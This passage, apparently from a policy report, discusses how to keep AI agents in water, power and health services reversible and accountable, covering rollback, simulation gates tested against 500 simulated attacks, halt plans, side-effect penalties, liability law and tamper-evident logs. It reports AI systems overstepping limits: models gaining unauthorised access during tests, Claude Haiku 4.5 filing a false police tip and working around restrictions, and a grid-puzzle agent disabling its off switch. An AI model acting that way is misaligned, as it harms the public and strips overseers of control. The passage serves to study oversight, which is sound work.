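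| Health | Reordering a call list before anyone phones | A mistaken boil-water notice, followed by a correction | A wrong drug that causes lasting injury |

The same command can belong in any of these columns. An operator can reclose a breaker a second after an agent opens it, and few customers will notice. If the breaker stays open for several hours, the vaccines in a clinic's refrigerator may be useless. When a utility classifies a command, it therefore has to consider how long the effect will last and who depends on the service.

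Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set strict conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, and the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change, so a boil-water notice can't be exactly undone once a resident has read it.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 software tools for agents. They judged that 203 of the tools do more than read information, and put 115 of those in the least reversible class. These were draft labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the labels and rated 67 tools as less reversible than the draft had. The tools do office and programming work, so these figures are weak evidence about equipment such as pumps. But Sufi helped devise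 the classes and still disagreed with about half of the draft labels he reviewed, so a utility can expect disagreement over how to classify operations such as opening a valve.

Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring a saved copy after an agent's edit erased changes that somebody else had made in the meantime. In the town, if the operator corrected a pump setting by hand at 2:30, an automatic undo might bring back all the settings from 2:00, including the wrong one. A safer method restores a setting only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, and leaves conflicts for a person to resolve.

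According to Zhai and colleagues, the available actions limit how well an agent can adapt to a change of plan, and a more capable model still can't unsend an email. Improvement therefore has to come from the tools. If the town's messaging system held every notice for three minutes before delivery, the health officer could cancel one before any resident received it, but every genuine warning would also arrive three minutes later.

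### Small steps that add up

Pumping groundwater day after day can do permanent damage, even though people can switch off a well pump at any moment. If the pumps take more than the rain replaces, the water level underground falls, and clay layers may compact and permanently lose some of their capacity to hold water. This compaction, a side effect that nobody ordered, lowered parts of California's San Joaquin Valley by more than 8 metres during the twentieth century.

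The power grid has a similar problem with heat. By an engineering rule of thumb, the insulation in a transformer ages twice as fast for every 6 degrees Celsius above its rated temperature. An agent that lets a transformer run 12 degrees too hot therefore uses up four hours of its life in one. If it does this for three hours a day and the transformer otherwise runs at its rated temperature, each day costs

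21 + 3 × 4 = 33 hours of life

A transformer built to last 40 years would then last about 29. The operator can reduce the load at the end of any hour, but she can't restore the insulation.

A limit on the size of each step would miss both cases. The utility should also limit the total change since a person last reviewed the situation, and measure that change where the damage occurs. For the wells, that means measuring the groundwater level, even if every pump is running at a permitted speed.

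### Physical limits and simulation

The safest way to deal with an irreversible action is to prevent it, preferably with equipment the AI system can't override. Many waterworks feed chemicals from a small "day tank" instead of directly from the main store. Suppose a town uses 20 million litres of water a day. At the normal dose of 1 milligram per litre, that takes 20 kilograms of chlorine, and the day tank holds 30. If a faulty controller ran the pump at ten times the normal dose, the tank would run out after 3.6 hours and the overdose would stop, even if nobody intervened. The day tank doesn't replace a pump with a hard upper limit, because residents could still get hurt before then, and the water would get no chlorine once the tank was empty.

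Where a fixed limit would be too crude, a utility can simulate each action before carrying it out. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate that does this for agents on a power grid. An agent can propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting off some customers or doing nothing, but it has no direct access to the equipment. The gate checks that the command has a valid form, then uses a digital copy of the grid to calculate its effect. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and cuts to customers stay within set amounts. Otherwise it blocks the command, lists the limits it would break and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

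Rafy tested the gate on a small standard network with 14 connection points. A random program proposed the actions in place of a language model, and it made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 simulated attacks.

| Method | Unsafe actions released in 500 attacks |
|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 |
| Check of the command's form | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The same model of the grid decided which actions were unsafe and which ones the gate released, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software works as written. Rafy therefore introduced errors into the gate's data. With customer demand off by up to 20 per cent at each point, the gate accepted 5.63 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the power lines could carry 20 per cent less than the gate's data indicated, it accepted 30.09 per cent. Errors in demand partly cancel out across a network, but overstated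 line capacities all make the grid look safer than it is.

The gate made nearly all decisions in less than half a millisecond, so it would be fast enough for a network of this size. But Rafy tested only single actions and did not model voltage limits or cascading failures. The gate could approve a series of commands that individually pass its checks but together leave the grid with no spare capacity. It also did not check whether an action could be undone, so it would treat a safe action that people could undo in a minute the same as a safe action they could never undo.

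### Rollback and compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to undo long database jobs. Programmers would split each job, called a saga, into steps and prepare a compensating action for each step. If the job failed partway, the computer would carry out the compensating actions in reverse order.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this approach to language-model agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions while it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of everything the other agents do. Zhai and colleagues studied how far back an agent should go when its user changes the instructions midway. Their method returns to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, it worked about as well as starting over and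 discarded about one-fifteenth as many finished steps.

A rollback has to restore the agent's memory as well as its surroundings. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that does both. If the utility restored only the notice agent's memory to 2:00, the agent would have no record of the notice it sent at 2:12 and might send it again. AgentRewind also carries over information from the abandoned attempt, which can help the agent avoid repeating a mistake.

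Undoing physical actions in reverse order can be wrong. Suppose an agent closes the valve to the eastern district and then starts flushing the pipes behind it. Reversing these steps would mean stopping the flushing and then opening the valve, which could send the bad water to the taps. Compensating actions also take time and carry their own risks. Flushing uses water that firefighters may need, and a chemical that removes excess chlorine can remove all the chlorine and leave the water unprotected against bacteria. A utility should limit and test its compensating actions as carefully as the original ones.

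### Trying an action on 2 per cent first

In a staged release, people or AI systems apply a change to a small part of the service and wait for the result before they extend it. Suppose the dosing agent wants to change the treatment of the eastern district's water, and the change is a bad one. The utility first tries it on 2 per cent of the district, or 600 of its 30,000 residents. There is an 80 per cent chance that somebody notices the problem before the full release. If the damage is proportional to the number of people affected, the average cost is

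0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 100% = 21.6%

of the damage from releasing the change to everyone at once. Nearly all of this comes from the one case in five where nobody notices, so it helps much more to improve detection than to shrink the trial.

| Plan | Average share of the full damage |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 100% |
| 2% first, 80% chance of detection | 21.6% |
| 1% first, 80% chance of detection | 20.8% |
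| 2% first, 95% chance of detection | 6.9% |
| 2%, then 20%, with an 80% chance of detection at each stage | 8.8% |

The last row assumes the second stage can catch what the first one missed. If the damage takes a month to appear and each stage lasts a day, adding stages won't help. The trial area also has to be typical of the district, because a trial in a street with new plastic pipes won't show what the change does to old lead ones.

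The 21.6 per cent figure averages two very different outcomes, since the damage on any given night is either 2 per cent or 100 per cent of the full amount. The utility can treat the average as an expected expense if the fault is compensable, but a one in five chance of the full damage is still unacceptable if that would include deaths. Staging also has a drawback when the change is good, because most residents have to wait for it, and in an emergency the wait may use up all the time available to intervene. The utility must also choose which 600 people take the risk first. If it always picks the same street because the valves there are convenient, the people who live there have reason to complain.

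### When switching off is dangerous

A utility can also grant permissions that expire. The dosing agent might get permission to raise the dose for two hours, after which the pump returns to its normal setting unless somebody renews the permission. This protects the town if the agent fails or everyone forgets about the change. But if the permission expires while bacteria are still in the pipes, the pump will lower the dose too soon.

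OpenAI can design Control Room to refuse everything when in doubt because a research job that produces no output rarely harms anyone. Water, power and medical care have no harmless "off" state. Someone whose insulin pump stops, for example, will become ill within hours.

Stopping an agent between two steps can be worse than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is switching a district from one water main to another, and the operator halts it after it has closed the old valve but before it has opened the new one. The district loses its water, and the falling pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. Stopping only one agent in a group creates a different problem, because the others may keep acting on outdated information. If the operator switches off only the sensor agent, for example, the dosing agent may keep using the sensor agent's last reading for hours.

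The halt button therefore needs a plan. For each task, the utility should decide whether to finish or reverse a halted agent's current step, which device then takes over, and in what order the agents stop. A supplier that can halt its model everywhere at once needs an even more careful plan. If 200 utilities used the model, a halt would switch them all to their fallbacks in the same minute, and many would look for the same relief staff.

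A fallback is only useful if people can operate it. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They still had equipment that worked manually and people who knew how to use it. A utility can check whether it has both by occasionally running a shift without its AI agents, starting on a quiet day with the agents ready to resume.

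### Two measures of irreversibility

Researchers have also tried to quantify irreversibility so that an AI system can avoid it without a list of forbidden actions. The two best-known measures are for systems that learn by maximising a score, called a reward. Each reduces the reward when an action closes off too many possibilities.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look at which situations, or states, a system can still reach. They write R(x; y) for how easily it can get from state x to state y. The value is 1 if it is already there, lower if it needs many steps, and 0 if it can never get there. With s′ for the state if the system had done nothing, s for the state after its action, and N for the number of possible states z, the penalty is

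d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach, counting any that have become easier as zero. Suppose there are ten states and the number of steps needed to reach them doesn't matter. If an action puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4.

In one grid puzzle, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A system with this penalty took a longer route that left the box movable. An older measure, which considers only whether the system can return to the comparison state, failed because it gave both routes the maximum penalty.

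The choice of comparison state matters as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues compared each new state with the starting state, the system took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the system had never acted, some versions collected a reward for rescuing a vase and then put it back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems.

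Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looks at goals instead of states. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals besides the real task. Q_i(s, a) stands for how well the system could still achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The system then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] ÷ Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

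where R(s, a) is now the reward for the task and λ sets the degree of caution. The formula penalises any change in what the system could achieve, including gains. If the system disables its own off switch, it can pursue almost every goal for longer, so the penalty is large.

In five small grid puzzles, a planning system with this penalty got the best outcome every time, even though its designers had chosen the auxiliary goals at random. A system with relative reachability got the best outcome in three and disabled its off switch in another. That system used the comparison that had led to the smashed vase, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five puzzles with their own design choices.

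Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in much larger simulated worlds. In one task, the system caused 39 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary system did and earned 11 per cent more reward. In another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When they set the penalty too high, the system stopped moving.

The town can't use either measure to decide whether to let an agent change its water. Relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, and 100 valves that are each either open or closed already have about 10³⁰ states. Attainable utility preservation avoids that calculation, but Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that in its original form it offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often things go wrong.

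Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a service that needs constant attention. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. A penalty based on that comparison would ignore coffee spilled in the car. The same applies to a waterworks during a contamination. Both measures are also based on what the AI system can still do, which may differ from what residents can still do. Unless people add weights, relative reachability counts the loss of each state equally, whether a valve has stuck or a resident has died.

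### Can people take the work back?

A utility may be able to undo every action its agents take and still depend on them to operate. Neither formula would measure this dependence, because all the valves would still move even if nobody remembered how to run them.

Skills can fade quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four clinics in Poland who had begun to use an AI tool that marks possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The clinics had also become busier, which may explain part of the decline, but all the doctors were experienced, which should have made them less prone to losing skill.

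Some skills last longer than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to fly by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. A water utility that checks only whether its operators can run a pump by hand may therefore miss the more serious loss. It should also test whether they notice a false reading.

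Replacing dismissed staff is harder than refreshing faded skills. Running one control-room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If the town has kept only two operators, each has to work 84 hours a week when the agents are off. They could manage a one-night rehearsal and probably a full week, but not the months it may take to train more operators. The utility should therefore compare how long its remaining operators can cover the post with how long it would take to train more.

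Dependence on a supplier can be just as hard to reverse. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the US company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 blind people with obsolete devices in their eyes. The patients had no other supplier to turn to. A utility is in a better position because it can negotiate before it buys. It can insist on owning its operating records in a format other software can read, and on enough notice before the supplier withdraws a model. A month's notice would be too short for the town with two operators, because training three more takes longer.

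## Who answers for what the AI systems do?

When harm can't be undone, people want to know who caused it and who will pay. If the town's five water agents come from several companies and together set a wrong chlorine dose, it may turn out that nobody chose the dose, or that a dozen people each contributed a little to it. The easiest person to blame is the operator who happened to be on duty.

### The responsibility gap

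Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People blame a machine's maker or user on the assumption that they knew how it would behave and could have prevented the harm. This is true of a manufacturer that writes every rule in advance, and of a user who ignores the manual. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour during use, so neither can predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

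Several philosophers reply that the responsibility gap doesn't exist or doesn't matter much. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that a commander can be responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does because she commands it. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. For example, a person may owe others an explanation without deserving punishment. Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that such gaps, if they occur, would be as worrying as others assume. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault.

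Testing also weakens Matthias's premise. Suppose the dosing agent sets an unsafe dose on 3 of 1,000 simulated nights. Nobody can predict which real night will go wrong, but the utility can expect

0.003 × 365 ≈ 1.1

bad nights a year. If it switches the agent on anyway, with no limit on the pump, it can't claim afterwards that nobody could have known.

The claim that no one is to blame is more plausible when AI agents interact in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, the law can make a company pay for the harm without proof that anyone was at fault.

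### Many hands

More often, many people each had some control. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Everyone involved could point to somebody else's mistake: the software had errors, the manufacturer had left out the hardware safety locks of earlier models, and operators had got used to frequent, cryptic error messages.

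Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A check by either company might have prevented the breach, but neither company's staff caught the problem in time.

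When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to assign blame even if every step was predictable. The remedy is mostly organisational and involves deciding beforehand who has to check what. The tracing condition for meaningful human control has a similar aim. It requires that at least one person understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

### The moral crumple zone

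Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident. This person is usually the one nearest to the accident and may have had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to decide who is responsible. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and reduced the staff in each car from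 two people to one.

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, since watching the road was the job. But Uber had designed that job, which required one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, and only the driver was convicted.

It is fair to hold the town's operator responsible if she had the time, information, competence and authority to stop the action. If she lacked any of these, the people who designed her job should answer for that.

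### What the law requires in December 2026

The main new laws impose duties on companies and public bodies, though they differ in which ones they cover. None of them makes an AI agent itself answerable.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Deployers must have competent people oversee it. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Article 26*, the European Commission's summary of their duties.

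These duties don't yet apply to water utilities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for this. By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

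Even after 2027, the Act won't treat every agent in a waterworks as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for high-risk status. The system must be a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of infrastructure such as the water supply, and the government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same agent could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town.

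Under the draft guidelines, a system that supervises another safety system counts as a safety component, but one that only improves efficiency does not. The town's checking agent could therefore count as a safety component. The dosing agent is harder to classify because it serves both safety and efficiency. A supplier might describe it as a tool for saving chemicals, since the amended Act defines a safety function by the purpose the provider intends. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people's health, so that description may not exempt it.

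The rules refer to an "AI system" and don't specify how to treat five agents from different suppliers. The 2026 regulation mentions agentic AI only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. If an integrator, a company that connects products from several suppliers, sells all five agents as one high-risk system, it is the provider. The suppliers must then give it the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement. The 2026 changes added fines for breaking this rule, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. If the utility buys the agents separately and connects them itself, it may become the provider, or there may be five providers and nobody with a clear duty to test the agents together.

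The new EU Product Liability Directive deals better with cases that involve several suppliers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court also considers how it can be expected to work with products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then have to settle their shares between themselves.

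This protection depends on evidence, and a utility that keeps logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could delete the records that would clear its operator before the first claim arrives. Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

In the United States, three state laws apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including cases where loss of control of an advanced model causes death or injury. The law doesn't define loss of control, and people disagree widely about what it means, so whether a developer has to report a poisoning could depend on which definition is used.

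New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

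| Law | Whom it binds | Does it cover agents from several suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Clearly only if somebody sells them as one system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software and component makers | Yes, for injured people's claims |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Only each developer's own models |
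| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Only each developer's own models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Audits examine the developer, not a utility's group of agents |

The three state laws leave out the utility and the integrator, so a developer could pass every audit while its model sent bad recommendations to another company's dosing agent. Older laws still bind the utility, whatever tools it uses. Under US drinking-water rules, for example, it has to warn customers about the most urgent violations within 24 hours.

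### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this and other cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

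The tip ended up as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Few parties were involved in this case because Anthropic both developed and ran the model. The delay was still two months, and a similar one is easy to imagine when a utility, an integrator and three suppliers each hold part of the evidence. Anthropic did publish the case, but a company that never looked for such actions would have had nothing to disclose.

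A legal deadline for reporting wouldn't necessarily have helped. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 starts only when someone discovers the incident, so it doesn't limit how long discovery may take. A false tip that injured nobody also probably isn't a critical safety incident under that law. A utility therefore needs its own limit on detection time. It could plant harmless errors in the agents' records and measure how long its staff take to find them.

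### Owners, identities and logs

Utilities may have even more trouble explaining what their AI systems did. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, but it concerns companies that mostly use AI for forecasts and maintenance, and working out what happened gets harder once several agents can act.

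The remedy starts with a named owner for each mandate, who has the power to change or withdraw it, and a named deputy for nights and holidays. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, what she may decide, what should make her intervene, whom she calls next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

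Each agent also needs its own identity, such as a secret digital key that its software uses to sign every message and command. The utility keeps a register that links the key to the agent's supplier, model version, permissions and owner. When an agent starts a helper, the helper gets its own key and a link to the agent that started it. If all five agents shared one password, the pump's records would show that "the AI" changed the dose, but nobody could tell which agent did it. Identities can also help outsiders. If Claude's tip had arrived with a signature linked to Anthropic, the police could have called the company the same day.

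An ordinary log is easy to alter. Energy Central's *AI Needs a Flight Recorder for the Grid*, a post on an energy industry site, recommends chaining the entries cryptographically. The software calculates a short fingerprint for each entry from its content and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. If someone later edits the entry for 2:11, its fingerprint no longer matches, and repairing the chain means recalculating that fingerprint and every later one. The utility could still rebuild the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour so that it can't secretly change anything more than an hour old.

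Even an unbroken chain of records proves only that the dosing agent received a chlorine value of 1.1, not that the water contained that much. It may also leave out the most important decisions. Utility Dive describes a security system that flags 10,000 events a day, of which an AI tool passes 500 to staff. Most utilities couldn't explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, so the log has to include decisions not to act.

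Many errors arise in exchanges between agents, so both sides should record each hand-off. Each record should contain the request, the evidence and its age, the part of the mandate that permits the request, and the reply. All the agents need synchronised clocks, since a two-minute difference could make a warning appear to come after the action it was meant to prevent. Energy Central's *The ROI Case for an AI Flight Recorder in Utility Operations* warns that existing logs serve troubleshooting, not accountability, and that suppliers and staff may give conflicting accounts after an incident.

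Even complete logs may not explain why an agent acted. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce because models can give different outputs for the same input and also depend on data, configurations and policies. Investigators should therefore rerun that night's events many times under the same conditions. If the agent sets the same wrong dose in 97 of 100 runs, a test would probably have exposed the fault. If it does so in only 2, the utility's tests may have missed the fault by chance. The reruns require the exact model version, so the contract has to oblige the supplier to keep it.

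### One wrong dose and five parties

Suppose a chlorine probe in the town's eastern district fails at 23:40. The sensor agent keeps reporting the last good value, 1.1 milligrams per litre, although the true level is falling. At 2:11 the dosing agent leaves the dose at 1.0 milligrams when the water needs 1.6, and the checking agent finds no contradiction. The operator confirms a routine summary at 2:14. By the weekend, 40 residents are ill.

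The cause is an update from the sensor agent's supplier, which made the agent repeat the last value when a probe failed instead of reporting a blank. The integrator installed the update and tested the sensor agent alone. The utility had decided against a separate chlorine meter to save money, and the drinking-water regulator had accepted the mandate based on a safety report for each agent, without asking for a test of all five together.

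If the only clear record is the operator's confirmation at 2:14, she becomes the crumple zone. To assign blame fairly, each party needs to have kept its own part of the story:

| Party | What it must have recorded | What the record would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Model versions, test results and a note on each change | Whether it warned customers about the repeated value |
| Integrator | Which update it installed, how it tested the group, and every hand-off between agents | Whether it knew of the change and skipped a joint test |
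| Utility | The mandate and its owner, refused safety measures, and staffing that night | Whether it accepted a known risk to save money |
| Operator | What her screen showed, how many other alerts she had, and what she did | Whether she could have noticed the old reading |
| Regulator | What evidence it requested, what it approved and any conditions | Whether it overlooked an obvious gap |

Small differences in these records change who is to blame. If the supplier's note didn't mention the repeated value, the supplier bears most of the blame. If the note explained it clearly, the integrator should have tested how the dosing agent would respond. If the integrator warned in writing that the agents needed a second meter, the utility shares the blame because it refused one.

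How far the operator is responsible depends mainly on what her screen showed. She had no reason to doubt a reading of "1.1 mg/l" unless the screen also showed "last measured 2 hours 31 minutes ago". Even then, investigators would need to know whether she had five minutes or 30 seconds to look at it, and whether she had the authority to raise the dose herself.

### Investigation and compensation

People who fear punishment have a reason to hide mistakes. Under international aviation rules, accident investigations are therefore meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps the investigators' official reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar investigative body for AI incidents could collect the logs from all five parties and publish what went wrong. Courts and employers could still punish somebody who had ignored a clear warning or deleted a log, but they would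 have to prove it separately.

The 40 residents shouldn't have to wait while the supplier and the integrator argue over the update. The United States has had a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with a covered injury can get compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. The town could set up a smaller fund and require each supplier to pay into it before connecting an agent.

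However, if the suppliers all paid the same amount whatever happened, a careless one would save money at the others' expense. The fund should therefore pay the residents first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. It would need the same records as the investigators to do that, so the town should refuse to connect any agent whose supplier won't provide them.

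## Which proposed lines hold up on hard cases?

A town that uses AI agents has to decide in advance which actions they may take without asking anyone. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed at least six ways to draw this line. Most sound reasonable in general but less so when applied to hard cases, such as a relay that cuts off a district or an order that confines a person at home.

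### Six proposed lines

The most familiar line requires a human decision before every consequential action. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published a version of it in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends that several AI agents approve an action with moderate stakes and that a person also approve one with high stakes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there.

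Another approach sets a maximum level of autonomy for each system. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a method from the oil company ExxonMobil that separates what AI agents can do from what the company allows them to do. Employers treat people the same way, since an engineer may know how to shut down a plant and still need permission. The method has five allowed autonomy levels:

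| Level | The person's role | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work and calls on the agents | Carry out one limited task at a time |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decides and acts | Give advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out several steps, if a person approves them, people can undo them, or safeguards limit the harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits, and handles exceptions | Act without approval for each step, even irreversibly |
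| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy in advance | Make and carry out decisions within that policy |

Assessors first rate the system's capability on a separate five-level scale, which sets the highest level it can receive. They then lower the level until the company finds the risk acceptable. They rate a group of agents as a whole, because agents can do things together that none of them can do alone. One group at ExxonMobil finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. A second group helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

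Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would ban agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints" and might therefore override human control. These "fully autonomous" agents are at the top of their scale, which starts with a model whose output a program displays. At the levels between, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides whether to continue. They reviewed the benefits and risks of agents for values such as safety and privacy, and concluded that risks rise as users give up control. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

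Governments have also reserved certain functions for people, most prominently the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements on this from seven nuclear-armed states. In 2024, the United States and China affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers the analysis a president sees before deciding.

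A line based on reversibility would let AI systems act alone only if people can undo the result. Zheng and colleagues partly use reversibility to separate A3 from A4. Whether an action meets this test can depend on who must be able to undo it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't reverse the removal, but the gym's staff may have been able to.

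Finally, the line could depend on whether people can still change the AI systems' goals and withdraw their authority to act. Chin and colleagues make the ability to change goals a condition of control, and Mitchell and colleagues want people to be able to say "no" when a system departs from human goals. As a practical version of this, CISA's guidance advises operators to set thresholds for going back to equipment without AI, and to know how to bypass or replace the AI system.

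### Five test cases

The five test cases are all actions that no person approves at the time. Relays cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. Google's AI system adjusts the cooling in a data centre. In the town with five water agents, the dosing agent changes the chlorine dose, using a pump that physically can't go below 0.8 or above 2 milligrams per litre. The notice agent tells 30,000 residents to boil their water. In the last case, an AI agent orders someone with a suspected infection to stay at home, under an imagined law that gives such orders legal force.

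Load shedding and AI-controlled cooling have worked this way for years, so a line that forbids them needs a very good reason. Chlorine dosing seems acceptable within the pump's limits if the fallback works. If the agents can reach a health officer in time, the officer should decide whether to issue the boil-water notice. If they can't, the notice should go out. A quarantine order should always come from a person. These are judgements, and someone who rejects one will rate the lines differently.

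The table shows whether each line would let the system act without a person's approval. An asterisk marks an implausible answer.

| Line | Load shedding | Cooling | Chlorine dosing | Boil-water notice | Quarantine order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision before every consequential action | No* | Yes | No* | No* | No |
| Maximum level of autonomy | No* | Yes, at A3 | Yes, at A3 | Only at A4 or A5 | Possible at A4 or A5* |
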